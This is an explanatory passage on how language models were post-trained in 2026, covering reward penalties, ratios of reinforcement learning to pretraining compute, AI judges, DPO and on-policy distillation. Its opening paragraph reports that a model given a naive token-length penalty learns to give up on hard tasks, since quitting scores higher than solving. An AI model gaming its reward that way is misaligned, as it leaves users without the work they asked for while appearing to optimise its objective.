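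Checking results with a program doesn't guarantee a good reward. Reflection AI, an American company, penalised its model Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, its chief technology officer, said in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) that a model trained with a naive version of this penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". Suppose a solution earns 1 point, each thousand tokens subtracts 0.1, and a hard problem takes 12,000 tokens. Solving it scores −0.2, while giving up immediately scores close to 0. Antonoglou said that Reflection overcame this with a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

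### More GPU time than pretraining

The ratios of reinforcement learning to pretraining that Lambert gives for recent models rest on figures that the developers published:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
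| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 400% |

DeepSeek reported GPU-hours directly. For Beam, Reflection reported using 6,144 GPUs for less than four weeks of pretraining, then 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning, so the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining is a minimum. The figure for Inkling 2 Small is much less certain because its developer, Thinking Machines, said pretraining took under three days but didn't say how many GPUs it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500.

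Marshall reports that Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during those four weeks. That is at most about four minutes of GPU time per attempt, including policy updates. OpenAI's 2020 summariser took 28 seconds per summary, on much slower hardware. Modern tasks are longer because an agent may write code, run it, read the errors and try again many times.

The trend also appears in companies' total computing, but the evidence is weaker. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In these estimates, pretraining falls from 67% of the companies' computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and neither company publishes such a breakdown.

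### Preferences in the recipes of 2026

Reinforcement learning returned, but the methods meant to replace it remained in use. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert describes current training as repeated rounds in which the model generates new answers, a reward model or a language model judge scores them, and DPO, PPO or rejection sampling updates the model. DPO is now often applied to new answers instead of a fixed set of human comparisons, much like the iterative version that Xu and colleagues tested.

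According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now relies heavily on AI judges for tasks without a checkable answer. This extends a change that began as DPO spread, when Zephyr and Tülu 2 learned mainly from GPT-4's preferences. A reward model trained on another model's preferences predicts what that model would prefer, so it reflects human judgement only as far as that model does.

Many developers also divide the work among specialist models. Xiaomi introduced one recipe for this with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Developers train a separate teacher for each domain with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combine the teachers' skills in one student by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the teacher for that domain gives a probability for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.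 In its basic form, this amounts to RLHF's KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model and no other reward. Developers can still train a chat teacher on preferences while training a mathematics teacher on checked answers.

Lambert's account lists the methods in use but not how much of the reward comes from people. GPU-hours are a poor measure of that share because tasks differ so much in length. In one day of training at Microsoft AI, the median instruction-following attempt took two minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Preference training could therefore use a small share of the computation and still have a large effect on how a model answers its users.
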